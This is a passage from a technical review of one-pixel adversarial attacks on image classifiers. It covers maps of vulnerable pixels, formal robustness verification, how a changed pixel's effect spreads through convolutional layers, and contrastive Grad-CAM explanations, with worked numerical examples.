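Nam and Kil used these patterns to shorten the search. When they tried one brightness value in ten and skipped the two outer rings, they still found 214 of the first network's 216 vulnerable images, in 1.69 seconds per image. Testing only every second pixel in every second row worked less well. They had predicted that this would find 94.5 percent of the attacks, because that share of vulnerable pixels lay in runs of two or more, but it found only 77.3 percent of the vulnerable images. The grid misses horizontal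 runs of any length that lie in a skipped row.

*Patterns of one-pixel attacks* describes an exhaustive search on an even simpler problem, a stripped-down version of estimating the pose of a surgical tool. The researchers had a formula for the correct decision boundary, and the search found regions of the image where attacks often succeeded.

### Maps of vulnerable regions

Trying every one-pixel change to a single CIFAR-10 photograph would take about 18 days at Nam and Kil's speed. Researchers who map vulnerable pixels in photographs therefore use searches that collect many successful attacks instead.

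Differential evolution is poorly suited to finding all of an image's vulnerable pixels because its candidates tend to converge on one spot. In *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the original attack ten times on each CIFAR-10 image. In the images where it succeeded, the ten runs together found only 1.3 to 2.7 different vulnerable pixels on average. Repeated runs therefore usually return the same few pixels, even when changing many others would also fool the classifier.

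Their own method, VrdAttack, lowers the score of candidates that lie close together. If $F_i$ is the original score of candidate $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between candidates $i$ and $j$, the adjusted score on CIFAR-10 is

$$F'_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}, \qquad s(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{4}\right)$$

The sum includes the candidate itself, for which $s = 1$. A candidate with a score of 0.9 and one neighbour at distance 1 gets $0.9 / 1.75 \approx 0.51$, so it ranks below an isolated candidate with a score of 0.6. After 100 generations, the program tests all 200 candidates separately and keeps those that change the prediction.

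Zhao and colleagues tried a third method, which goes through all 1,024 pixels and uses 40 evaluations to find a colour for each. The table compares the three methods on 1,000 correctly classified photographs.

| CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks | ResNet18 | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable images: VrdAttack | 28.4% | 32.6% | 60.2% |
| Vulnerable images: ten ordinary runs | 27.2% | 32.0% | 58.4% |
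| Vulnerable images: pixel by pixel | 28.5% | 32.1% | 60.0% |
| Vulnerable pixels per image: VrdAttack | 37.3 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Vulnerable pixels per image: ten ordinary runs | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Vulnerable pixels per image: pixel by pixel | 23.3 | 31.9 | 30.6 |

The pixel counts are averages over the vulnerable images only. The share of images found vulnerable differs by at most two percentage points across the three methods, which suggests that they miss few vulnerable images. But all three use differential evolution to choose colours, so they could be missing the same images.

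The pixel counts are less certain. The pixel-by-pixel method found fewer vulnerable pixels than VrdAttack even though it visited every pixel, so 40 evaluations are often too few to find a colour that works. VrdAttack's counts are also minimums. It can't report more than 200 pixels, and its scoring pushes candidates apart, so it may miss vulnerable pixels in dense clusters.

VGG-16's rate of 60.2 percent is about twice the 31.4 percent that Su and colleagues found for their version on correctly classified photographs. The two versions have similar accuracy, so accuracy is a poor predictor of how many images one pixel can affect.

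Zhao and colleagues separated each object from its background with a segmentation program and some manual work. Between 61 and 67 percent of the vulnerable images had at least one vulnerable pixel in the background, and 29 to 40 percent of all vulnerable pixels were in the background. Whether that second share is high depends on how much of the photographs is background. If the background covered half of the area, a background pixel would be less likely to be vulnerable than a pixel on the object.

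The location of vulnerable pixels also depends on the classes. Attacks that turned cats into dogs, or dogs into cats, mostly changed a pixel on the animal. Attacks often turned ships into airplanes by changing a background pixel, but the reverse was less common. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because of shared backgrounds, as about 60 of 100 ship photographs contained sky, but only 7 of 100 airplane photographs contained sea. Su and colleagues gave a different, geometric explanation for the same imbalance.

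The three networks had mostly different vulnerable pixels. Any two shared only 5.4 to 7.9 percent of them, and all three shared 1.2 percent. When Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18 on images attacked with PGD, the share of vulnerable images fell from 28.4 to 14.0 percent. It fell to 9.7 percent with TRADES, a related training method. But about half of the remaining vulnerable pixels lay in the background, compared with 29 percent after ordinary training.

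### Vulnerable regions and explanation maps

A map of vulnerable pixels marks the places where some change, however large, alters the prediction. It can differ from an explanation map even when both are accurate.

Suppose the true class leads by 0.5, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Brightening pixel A reduces the lead at a rate of 2 per unit of brightness, but A is already at 0.9, so turning it white removes only 0.2. Brightening pixel B reduces the lead at a rate of 0.8, but B is at 0.1, so turning it white removes 0.72. Only B is vulnerable, although a gradient-based map would give A the higher score.

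Vulnerable pixels still overlap somewhat with salient ones. *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps* (Wang, Sun and Wang, 2020) plotted the pixel changes in successful attacks and the network's confidence in the target class. It found that successful attacks always group into regions, and that attacks are more likely to succeed in areas with high saliency. This agrees with the partial overlap that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found on ImageNet.

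Zhao and colleagues emphasise example images in which the vulnerable regions clearly differ from the regions that explanation methods mark as important, and they ask whether researchers need to rethink what makes a region important. Example images can't show how common such differences are. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the explanation map is unfaithful, because a pixel can be vulnerable without contributing much to the original prediction, as the calculation with pixels A and B shows.

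### Proving that a few pixels cannot change the prediction

Exhaustive search becomes impractical when an attacker can change several pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, even before counting their possible values. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead. For an image $x$ with predicted class $t$ and a budget of $d$ pixels, a verifier tries to prove that

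$$\min_{j \neq t}\; \min_{\|x'-x\|_0 \le d} \big(y^t(x') - y^j(x')\big) > 0$$

This means class $t$ still scores higher than every other class, whichever $d$ pixels change and whatever valid values they take. A proof for three pixels therefore also covers changes to one or two pixels.

The verifier calculates a lower bound on the lead. It goes through the network layer by layer and encloses each unit's output between two linear functions of the pixels. Because these functions are linear, the verifier can find the worst case by calculating how much each pixel could reduce the lead and subtracting the $d$ largest reductions. If the lead is 2.0 and the largest reductions are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, changing three pixels leaves a lead of at least 0.4. A negative bound does not prove that an attack exists, because the linear functions can overestimate the effect of the pixels.

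The bounds are tighter when fewer pixels can change, so verifiers work with blocks, which are sets of pixels that may change while the rest of the image stays fixed. Every set of $d$ pixels has to fit inside at least one block, and a collection of equal-sized blocks with this property is called a covering design. For example, the blocks ABC, ABD and BCD cover all six pairs of the pixels A, B, C and D with three proofs. For single pixels, the blocks do not need to overlap, so the 28 rows of an MNIST image would be enough.

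If a proof fails for one block, the verifier divides the block into smaller ones. If it fails for a block of only $d$ pixels, an exact solver either completes the proof or finds an attack. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) presents Calzone, a verifier that uses this approach. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces Calzone's successor, CoVerD, which can start with blocks of different sizes and estimates which covering will take the least time.

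Calzone and CoVerD calculate their bounds as if all the pixels in a block could change at once, which overstates what an attacker who can change only $d$ pixels can do. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, instead calculate bounds over the convex hull of the permitted images, the smallest convex set that contains them. On the most difficult tests, this made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

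*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. Its verifier can fix the location of one changed pixel at a time and let the others be anywhere. It first samples some cases to estimate which kind of division will be faster. With a budget of five pixels and a time limit of 30 minutes, it completed 641 of 740 proofs, compared with 375 for the convex-hull version of CoVerD and 100 for the original. The short time limit may have disadvantaged CoVerD, since its developers allowed five hours per image in their own tests.

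FocusBranch's success rate was 99.8 percent for three pixels, 98.8 percent for four, 86.6 percent for five and 57 percent for six. These rates leave out images with a known attack, so the share of all images proved safe is lower. For example, one of the MNIST networks classified 98 of 100 images correctly. With five pixels, 25 of the 98 had a known attack, FocusBranch proved 69 safe, and 4 remained undecided. With three pixels, 11 had a known attack and FocusBranch proved the other 87 safe.

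FocusBranch stops at the first attack it finds, so it does not produce a map of vulnerable pixels. But a verifier could make one by treating each pixel as its own block with $d = 1$. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this would take 1,024 checks instead of 17 billion evaluations.

### Larger images and networks

There is much less evidence from verification for colour photographs than for digits. Deng and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, with 4,852 neurons, on ten photographs. The network classified nine correctly, and four of those had a known attack with at most three pixels. FocusBranch proved four of the remaining five safe. The largest network in the study, with 34,688 neurons, classified MNIST digits, and a successful proof for three pixels took 13 minutes on average.

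Another approach, randomised ablation, changes the classifier. The network classifies many copies of an image, each with different parts removed, and the majority vote becomes the prediction. This can provide strong guarantees about the vote, but they do not show which pixels are vulnerable when the network classifies the whole image.

A 224 × 224 colour image has about 840 billion one-pixel variants, too many to search exhaustively in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and found that 11.7 percent were vulnerable with AlexNet and 10.7 percent with ResNet50. The vulnerable photographs had an average of 28.5 known vulnerable pixels with AlexNet and 21.6 with ResNet50. That is about 0.05 percent of the image, compared with about 4 percent on CIFAR-10. The difference may be partly because the search used only 800 candidates for 50,176 pixels. Blank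 areas on a map of these results may therefore still contain vulnerable pixels, unlike those on Nam and Kil's digit maps.

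## Measurements inside the network: how one pixel's effect spreads

Searches can find an image's vulnerable pixels. To see how changing one of them affects the network between input and label, researchers run the clean and attacked images through the same network and compare the feature maps layer by layer. The effect of a single pixel can reach every part of the last feature maps. This also happens in many failed attacks, so the spread alone does not explain why an attack succeeds.

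### How far a change can reach

Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the name projective field for the forward counterpart of the receptive field: the area of a feature map that one pixel can affect. With 3 × 3 filters that move one step at a time, it grows at the same rate as the receptive field and covers 7 × 7 positions by the third layer. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a general limit. A changed square $p$ pixels wide can reach at most

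$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

positions along each side of a feature map, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $s$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring receptive fields. For one pixel, $p = 1$ and the limit is $r/s$, rounded up.

Pooling layers speed up the spread. They merge each block of neighbouring positions, usually 2 × 2, into one, so the next filter covers twice as much of the image in each direction. Convolutions that move two steps at a time have a similar effect. The table shows how the effect of one pixel near the centre of a CIFAR-10 photograph spreads through a small network with six 3 × 3 convolutions and two pooling layers.

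| Layer | Size of feature map | Positions the pixel can reach | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 × 32 | 3 × 3 | 0.9% |
| Convolution 2 | 32 × 32 | 5 × 5 | 2.4% |
| Pooling | 16 × 16 | 3 × 3 | 3.5% |
| Convolution 3 | 16 × 16 | 5 × 5 | 9.8% |
| Convolution 4 | 16 × 16 | 7 × 7 | 19% |
| Pooling | 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 | 25% |
| Convolution 5 | 8 × 8 | 6 × 6 | 56% |
| Convolution 6 | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 | 100% |

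With pooling, a single pixel can affect every cell of the last feature maps, which Grad-CAM normally uses. A pixel in the background can therefore alter cells that lie over the object. Without pooling, six convolutions would spread the pixel's effect to only 13 × 13 positions, or 17 percent of the map.

These figures are upper limits, and the effect is usually strongest in the middle of the area. After three convolutions, 729 paths lead from the pixel to the 7 × 7 block of positions it can reach, with 49 ending at the central position and one at each corner. If all the weights were equal, the central 3 × 3 positions would receive about half of the total effect. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves a similar result for the influence of input pixels on a unit, which in many cases follows a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction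 of the theoretical receptive field.

### What strengthens or cancels a change

Suppose a filter has nine weights of 0.5 and the pixel changes by 1. Nine outputs then change by 0.5 each. Each change is half as large as the original, but their combined Euclidean length is $\sqrt{9 \times 0.25} = 1.5$, so the total change has grown. The next layer may add these changes up or cancel them. For example, if two neighbouring units both rise by 0.5, the output of a filter that gives them weights of 1 and −1 does not change.

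ReLU can block a change, pass part of it or pass all of it, depending on the size of the change and the rest of the image, but it never makes the change larger. If a unit's sum is −0.5, a rise of 0.3 has no effect because the output stays at zero. A rise of 0.8 brings the sum to 0.3, so the output rises by only 0.3. If the sum was already 2, the output rises by the full 0.8.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block. In a block with the values 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, raising 0.4 to 0.8 does not change the output, but raising it to 1.5 increases the output by 0.6. Average pooling would pass on a quarter of the change in both cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude from a theoretical analysis in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* that larger feature maps help a network resist perturbations before average pooling, but not before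 max pooling. The result for average pooling fits the arithmetic, since each position counts for less in an average over more positions.

The overall growth has a limit. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states it for networks with ReLU:

$$\|\delta^{(l)}\|_2 \le \sigma_{\max}(W^{(l)})\, \|\delta^{(l-1)}\|_2$$

Here $\delta^{(l)}$ is the change in the outputs of layer $l$, and $\sigma_{\max}(W^{(l)})$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch any change. Three layers with a factor of 2 could make a change up to eight times as large. The formula shows only that a layer with a factor above 1 can amplify the change, although the paper says that it does. A factor below 1 guarantees that the change shrinks.

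### Propagation maps

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured the spread directly. Their propagation maps compare the feature maps of the clean image, $FM_{i,k}$, with those of the attacked image, $FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}$, where $i$ is the layer and $k$ the filter. At each position, one version of the map takes the largest difference over all the filters of the layer, and the other takes the average:

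$$PM^{\max}_i = \max_k \big(FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\big), \qquad PM^{\text{avg}}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_k \big(FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\big)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of filters. These formulas use signed differences, so they treat a rise and a fall differently. Suppose three filters have outputs of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 at some position on the clean image, and 0.4, 1.4 and 0.5 on the attacked one. The signed differences are 0.6, −1.2 and 0. Their maximum is 0.6, which misses the largest change, and their average is −0.2 because the rise and the fall partly cancel. With absolute differences, the maximum is 1.2 and the average 0.6.

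The workshop version of *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2020) has absolute differences in both formulas. The results are the same in both versions, and the 2019 abstract already mentions "absolute difference values", so the signed formulas are probably a misprint.

The colour scale of each map runs up to the highest value in that layer's original feature maps. A bright spot therefore means that some filter changed by nearly as much as the layer's strongest response to the clean image. But taking the maximum across filters can exaggerate the growth, because deeper layers usually have more filters. If each filter independently had a 5 percent chance of a large change at a given position, the chance of at least one large change there would be 56 percent with 16 filters and 96 percent with 64.

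### Successful and failed attacks look alike

Vargas and Su ran 1,000 attacks on a ResNet using CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their input to their output, so a change can also bypass a block. They used differential evolution with the original settings and excluded images the network already misclassified. Of the 1,000 attacks, 318 succeeded.

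In one successful attack, which changed the prediction to "automobile", the effect began as a small spot and then spread. By the last layer, more than a quarter of the map showed a strong change. The maximum difference grew in some layers and fell slightly in others, while the average difference stayed about the same. All the successful attacks examined had similar maps.

They then moved the changed pixel to places where the attack failed. In a photograph of a cat, the effect faded until it was almost invisible in the last layer. In a photograph of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99 to 52 percent, but the label did not change. In a photograph of an airplane, the effect also spread strongly, but the confidence fell only from 100 to 99 percent.

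In the airplane example, the large internal change barely lowered the probability but may have greatly reduced the score, because a probability close to 100 percent changes little even when the score falls a lot. If "100 percent" was really 99.99 percent and a single rival had all the remaining probability, airplane's lead fell by half, from 9.2 to 4.6. For the horse, the lead over the runner-up was at least 4.6 before the change and could have been as small as 0.08 afterwards. Vargas and Su report only the probabilities, so the actual leads are unknown.

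Averaged across all attacks, the difference per layer was also very similar for successful and failed attempts, and in both groups the effect expanded in the deeper layers. The only visible difference was in the starting position, with successful attacks mostly near the centre of the image and failed ones tending to be farther out and more evenly spread.

One reason for this similarity is that propagation maps measure the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the true class leads by $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two units in the last layer. The lead shrinks by 1 if $a$ falls by 0.5 and $b$ rises by 0.5, but it stays the same if both rise by 0.5. The average absolute difference is 0.5 in either case. The original lead also matters, since losing 1 changes the label if the lead was 0.8 but not if it was 3. A better measure would weight each unit's change by its effect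 on the lead and compare the total with the lead on the clean image.

### Measurements of other attacks

Later measurements of this kind mostly concern attacks that change every pixel slightly, and they also suggest that size and direction behave differently. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) studied FGSM and its iterated versions. The normalised size of the change stayed small in the convolutional layers and jumped in the final, fully connected layer. The cosine distance, which measures how far the direction of a layer's output has turned, showed the opposite pattern, growing in the convolutional layers. Convolutional layers can therefore help cause a wrong prediction even when the size of the change grows little.

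Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how much the change grows from each layer to the next. They divided the squared change in a layer by the number of values in that layer, so that layers of different sizes are comparable:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{j=1}^{N_k}\big(u'_{k,j} - u_{k,j}\big)^2$$

Here $u_{k,j}$ and $u'_{k,j}$ are the $j$-th values in layer $k$ for the clean and the attacked image, and $N_k$ is the number of values in the layer. The growth factor from one layer to the next is essentially the ratio $d_{k+1}/d_k$. Across 12 combinations of networks and image collections, the largest growth factor accounted for about 70 percent of their sum. At least one growth factor exceeded its normal limit in 87.51 percent of attacked images, compared with 3.57 percent of images with harmless changes such as crops, flips and noise.

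The second comparison is less striking than it looks because Yun and colleagues set the limits using harmless changes, so those changes were bound to exceed them only rarely. A crop or a flip also alters most of the pixels from the start, which leaves less room for growth. The study did not compare successful attacks with failed ones, a comparison that propagation maps also leave unresolved.

It did not include one-pixel attacks either, but the same measure would work for them. Moving all three colour values of one pixel across their full range gives $d_0 = 3/3072 \approx 0.001$ for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Moving every value by 8/255, a common limit in other attacks, gives almost the same number. The two kinds of attack could therefore start at the same size and differ only in how concentrated the change is.

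Successful attacks can affect a network's internal features differently. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) examined a ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, which break down a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the last stage, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, but FGSM attacks activated only 1.02 times as many.

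### The neighbouring-pixel test

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet and on LeNet, a much smaller and older convolutional network. For each successful attack, they made the same colour change to one random pixel of the original image instead, and then to one of the eight pixels next to the attacked one.

| Test by Vargas and Su | LeNet | ResNet |
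|---|---|---|
| Successful original attacks | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
| Same change on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Attacking an adjacent pixel succeeded about seven times as often as attacking a random one on LeNet, and ten times as often on ResNet. With this many attacks, chance can't explain these gaps, though it could explain the small difference between 33.1 and 31.3 percent.

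Judging by the random-pixel rates, the same change would have worked at about 50 of the 1,024 positions on LeNet and 32 on ResNet, averaged over the vulnerable images. The ResNet figure is close to the number of vulnerable pixels that Zhao and colleagues found per image on their ResNet18, although they allowed any colour. Only two or three of these positions are direct neighbours of the attacked pixel. The rest could form a larger cluster around it or lie elsewhere in the image.

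### Are receptive fields the vulnerable part?

Vargas and Su conclude from these results that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields, not pixels or neurons. They argue that a change to one input affects the whole convolution, so changing a nearby pixel in the same receptive field should have the same effect. They also cite the similar rates for two very different networks as support.

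A filter has a different weight for each position, so the effect of changing a pixel depends on which weight it falls under. If the weights in a row are 1, 0 and −1, increasing the value of a pixel under the first weight raises the output, increasing one under the second has no effect, and increasing one under the third lowers it. Because the filter slides across the image, moving the changed pixel one step to the right moves the whole pattern of output changes one step to the right. If later layers are not very sensitive to such a small shift, the prediction may still flip. But the results of ReLU and max pooling also depend on the surrounding image, so the effect may be lost.

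This would explain why neighbours often work but still fail two times out of three. A neighbour that fails may still share the weakness, since it might work with a different colour. When Nam and Kil tried every brightness, most vulnerable pixels lay side by side. The stopping rule may also have contributed to the failures, because if the search stops soon after the label flips, even a slightly weaker effect at the next pixel is not enough to flip it.

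The similar rates on LeNet and ResNet are weak evidence that shared receptive fields explain the results. LeNet traditionally uses 5 × 5 filters, while ResNet uses mostly 3 × 3. Two pixels side by side share 80 percent of the positions they affect in a first layer with 5 × 5 filters, but only 67 percent with 3 × 3 filters. If shared receptive fields were the whole explanation, one might expect the rates to differ. Vargas and Su also predict similar rates for networks with similar architectures, but LeNet and ResNet have different architectures.

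Similarities between neighbouring pixels could also explain why attacks succeed more often on them than on random pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and belong to the same object, so the same change creates a similar contrast in a similar place. A random pixel is often farther from the centre, where attacks succeed less often. A fairer comparison would use distant pixels that have a similar colour, belong to the same object and are equally far from the centre. Measuring success at distances of two, three and more pixels, on networks that differ only in filter size, would show whether the vulnerable area grows with the receptive field.

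### Changing the receptive field

Defences against adversarial patches provide some evidence, because they deliberately limit the receptive field. With receptive fields 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a 224 × 224 image gives 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and one pixel can affect at most nine of them. However, *PatchGuard* (2020) points out that a few very large values can still dominate when the network averages over all positions. If the true class leads by 0.5 at each of the other 667 positions, a lead of just over 37 for a wrong class at each of the nine affected positions is enough to reverse the prediction. *PatchGuard* therefore also looks for and removes such extreme values.

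*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) reports that segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, are more vulnerable to patches when they have wider receptive fields. It attributes this vulnerability mainly to attention, which connects distant parts of the image. In the neighbouring-pixel study, however, the shallow LeNet was more vulnerable than the deep ResNet. Morshed and colleagues attribute this to LeNet's "coarse receptive fields", but the two networks differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the cause.

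Both training and architecture affect how vulnerable a network is to the one-pixel attack. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training a ResNet18 on attacked images halved the share of vulnerable photographs. Such training doesn't change the size of a receptive field, so that size can't account for the difference. However, *DeepDefense* (2025) found that models trained in different ways were similarly vulnerable, and attributed this to weak input positions that similar architectures share.

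Vision transformers could help to separate the explanations, because they cut the image into fixed patches. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch boundary enter the network separately, even though they look much alike in the photograph. If a change that works on one pixel worked less often on a neighbour across the boundary than on a neighbour in the same patch, the structure of the network would be at least part of the cause. If it worked equally often, the similarity of neighbouring pixels would be the more likely explanation. The test would need to compare pixels at equal distances from the patch centres, because sensitivity may also vary within a patch. Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, added up the gradients for 1,000 photographs and, separately, for 1,000 images of random noise, and both times found the transformers more sensitive at the centre of each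 patch than at its edges. Gradients alone do not show how often a one-pixel attack would work.

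## Calculation: why the explanation map moves when the prediction flips

When a one-pixel attack changes the predicted class, the predicted-class map switches to explaining the new class, so it can move even if the map for each class is unchanged. The attack can also change the map for a single class, because it alters the feature maps and gradients used to compute that map. A short calculation separates these two causes.

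### Splitting the change in two

Let $M(c,x)$ be the explanation map for class $c$ on image $x$. The true class is $t$, the adversarial class is $a$, the clean image is $x$ and the attacked image is $x'$. The predicted-class map goes from $M(t,x)$ to $M(a,x')$. Subtracting and adding the adversarial class's map on the clean image gives

$$M(a,x') - M(t,x) = \underbrace{\big[M(a,x') - M(a,x)\big]}_{\text{fixed-class change}} + \underbrace{\big[M(a,x) - M(t,x)\big]}_{\text{class change}}$$

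The pixel must have caused the fixed-class change, which compares the same class's maps on the clean and attacked images. The class change compares two classes' maps on the clean image, so that difference existed before the attack.

The calculation can also go through the true class's map on the attacked image:

$$M(a,x') - M(t,x) = \big[M(t,x') - M(t,x)\big] + \big[M(a,x') - M(t,x')\big]$$

Both equations are correct, but they can give different amounts for the two causes. A full account therefore needs all four maps, for both classes on both images, because the two predicted-class maps alone cannot separate the two causes. Kotyan and Vargas computed all four for their ResNet.

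The subtraction also needs maps in their original units. Plotting software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which hides any change that makes the whole map stronger or weaker.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network ends in two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, one for "cat" evidence and one for "dog" evidence. Each class score is the mean of its feature map (average pooling) multiplied by a weight of 1. On the clean image, the cat evidence is 4 at the top left and zero elsewhere, so the "cat" score is 4/4 = 1.0. The dog evidence is 3 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere, so the "dog" score is 3/4 = 0.75 and the network predicts "cat".

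For networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which weights the feature maps by the last layer's own weights. In this small network, the explanation map for each class is therefore a copy of its feature map. (The gradient formula gives a weight of 1/4 instead of 1, but this factor is the same for every cell and does not alter the picture.)

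The table shows three attacks, each of which changes one cell of one feature map.

| | "Cat" map | "Dog" map | "Cat" score | "Dog" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4 at top left | 3 at bottom right | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Case A | 4 at top left | 5 at bottom right | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Case B | 4 at top left | 4 at top right, 3 at bottom right | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Case C | 2 at top left | 3 at bottom right | 0.50 | 0.75 |

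In case A, the pixel strengthens the dog evidence at the bottom right. The bright spot of the predicted-class map jumps from the top left to the bottom right entirely because the predicted class changes. The dog map already had its only bright spot at the bottom right before the attack, so the pixel did not move it there, although it acted in the same place. The pixel only raised the spot's value from 3 to 5, and rescaling the map would hide that increase.

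In case B, the pixel adds dog evidence at the top right, where there was none. The brightest cell of the dog map moves there from the bottom right, so the map moves even with the class held fixed. The cat map is the same on both images, so a researcher who compared only the maps for cat, the true class, would find no change.

In case C, the pixel weakens the evidence for "cat", so "dog" wins even though its own score does not rise. The dog map highlights the bottom right, diagonally opposite the changed cell, as it did on the clean image. The two equations give different values for the fixed-class change. It is zero if the calculation goes through the dog map on the clean image, and −2 at the top left if it goes through the cat map on the attacked image.

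After rescaling, cases A and C produce identical pairs of predicted-class maps, with a bright top left before the attack and a bright bottom right after it. These maps alone cannot distinguish the two cases, even though the pixel had its effect in opposite corners.

In a trained network, one pixel usually changes many cells in many feature maps, and a feature can count for one class and against another.

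### Maps of the difference between two classes

The label flips when the score of "dog" overtakes that of "cat", so a map of the difference between the two scores is more to the point than a map of either score. Let

$$D(x) = M(a,x) - M(t,x)$$

with negative values kept. On the clean image, $D$ is −4 at the top left and 3 at the bottom right. After the attack in case C, it is −2 and 3. Subtracting the clean map from the attacked one leaves 2 at the top left and zero elsewhere, so the change appears where the pixel acted. Divided by the four cells, it gives 0.5, which is exactly how far the pixel moved the balance between the classes, from a deficit of 0.25 for "dog" to a lead of 0.25. The same subtraction gives 2 at the bottom right in case A and 4 at the top right in case B.

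The comparison needs the difference maps of both images, with their positive and negative values. In case C, the attacked image's map still has its highest value at the bottom right, and the final ReLU of ordinary Grad-CAM would erase the −2 at the top left. The two ways of splitting disagree by exactly the change in $D$, since the class change is $D(x)$ in one and $D(x')$ in the other.

Maps that compare classes are called contrastive maps. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) motivates them with a linear classifier. If the weight of one feature rises by the same amount for every class, each class's map changes, but the predictions and the differences between the maps do not. A shared feature in the small network has a similar effect. Suppose the pixel in case C also adds 4 units of "fur" at the top right, which counts equally for cats and dogs. The ordinary dog map is then brightest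 at the top right, although the fur did not contribute to the flip, while the difference map is zero there.

Wang and Wang compare three versions:

- Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes. With 200 classes, each rival counts for only 1/199, and the result looks almost the same as the ordinary map.
- Max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest rival. For the two leading classes, the maps are exact negatives of each other.
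- Weighted contrast, their own proposal, subtracts the maps of all the rivals, weighted by how strongly the network favours each one.

The formula for weighted contrast is

$$M_w(t,x) = M(t,x) - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s M(s,x), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y^s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y^k}}$$

For a one-pixel attack, the useful comparison is between the true class and the adversarial class, on both the clean and attacked images. Choosing the strongest rival separately for each image could change the pair, because the runner-up on the clean image may not be the class that wins after the attack.

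Weighted contrast has a convenient property. For many gradient-based maps, including Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, it is proportional to the map for the class probability. This follows from the derivative of softmax:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y^s\Big)$$

Kotyan and Vargas compute their Grad-CAM maps from probabilities, so those maps are already contrastive, while maps made from scores are not. The factor in front matters when comparing raw maps, because it is 0.0099 at a probability of 99 percent and 0.2475 at 55 percent. If a network assigns 99 percent probability to the true class before the attack and 55 percent to the adversarial class after it, the same contrast gives a map 25 times as strong on the attacked image. The attacks by Su and colleagues on the original CIFAR-10 images typically produced adversarial probabilities near 55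 percent.

Ordinary maps can hide the difference between two classes almost completely. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the network labelled a photograph of a black-footed albatross "northern fulmar" with 73.1 percent probability, against 22.1 percent for the albatross. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both species highlighted the bird. Blurring the areas that counted against the albatross should have raised its probability. When Wang and Wang used the ordinary albatross map to choose those areas, the probability fell to 1.3 percent, but when they used the contrastive map, it rose to 83.5 percent.

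*"Why Not Other Classes?"* repeated this kind of test on photographs of 200 bird species, using images in which the second most probable class had a probability above 10 percent. On average, that class had 29.0 percent of the top two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything except the areas that ordinary Grad-CAM marked in its favour raised this share to 40.6 percent, and doing the same with the contrastive map raised it to 77.6 percent. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, retrained the network and got similar results: the share rose from 28.8 percent to 46.1 percent with Grad-CAM and 75.9 percent with the contrastive map. Their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the originals, which they attributed to a plotting procedure that the original paper does not describe.

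Among other contrastive methods, the one in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) feeds gradients for the question "Why P, rather than Q?" into Grad-CAM, and *Finer-CAM* (2025) lets the user set how strongly to subtract a similar class. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues review 57 papers and describe a general move towards such comparisons.

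Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a different modification, which reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in a class. This change would not help in case C. The cat evidence does not affect the dog score in the small network, so the reversed map for "dog" would be blank.

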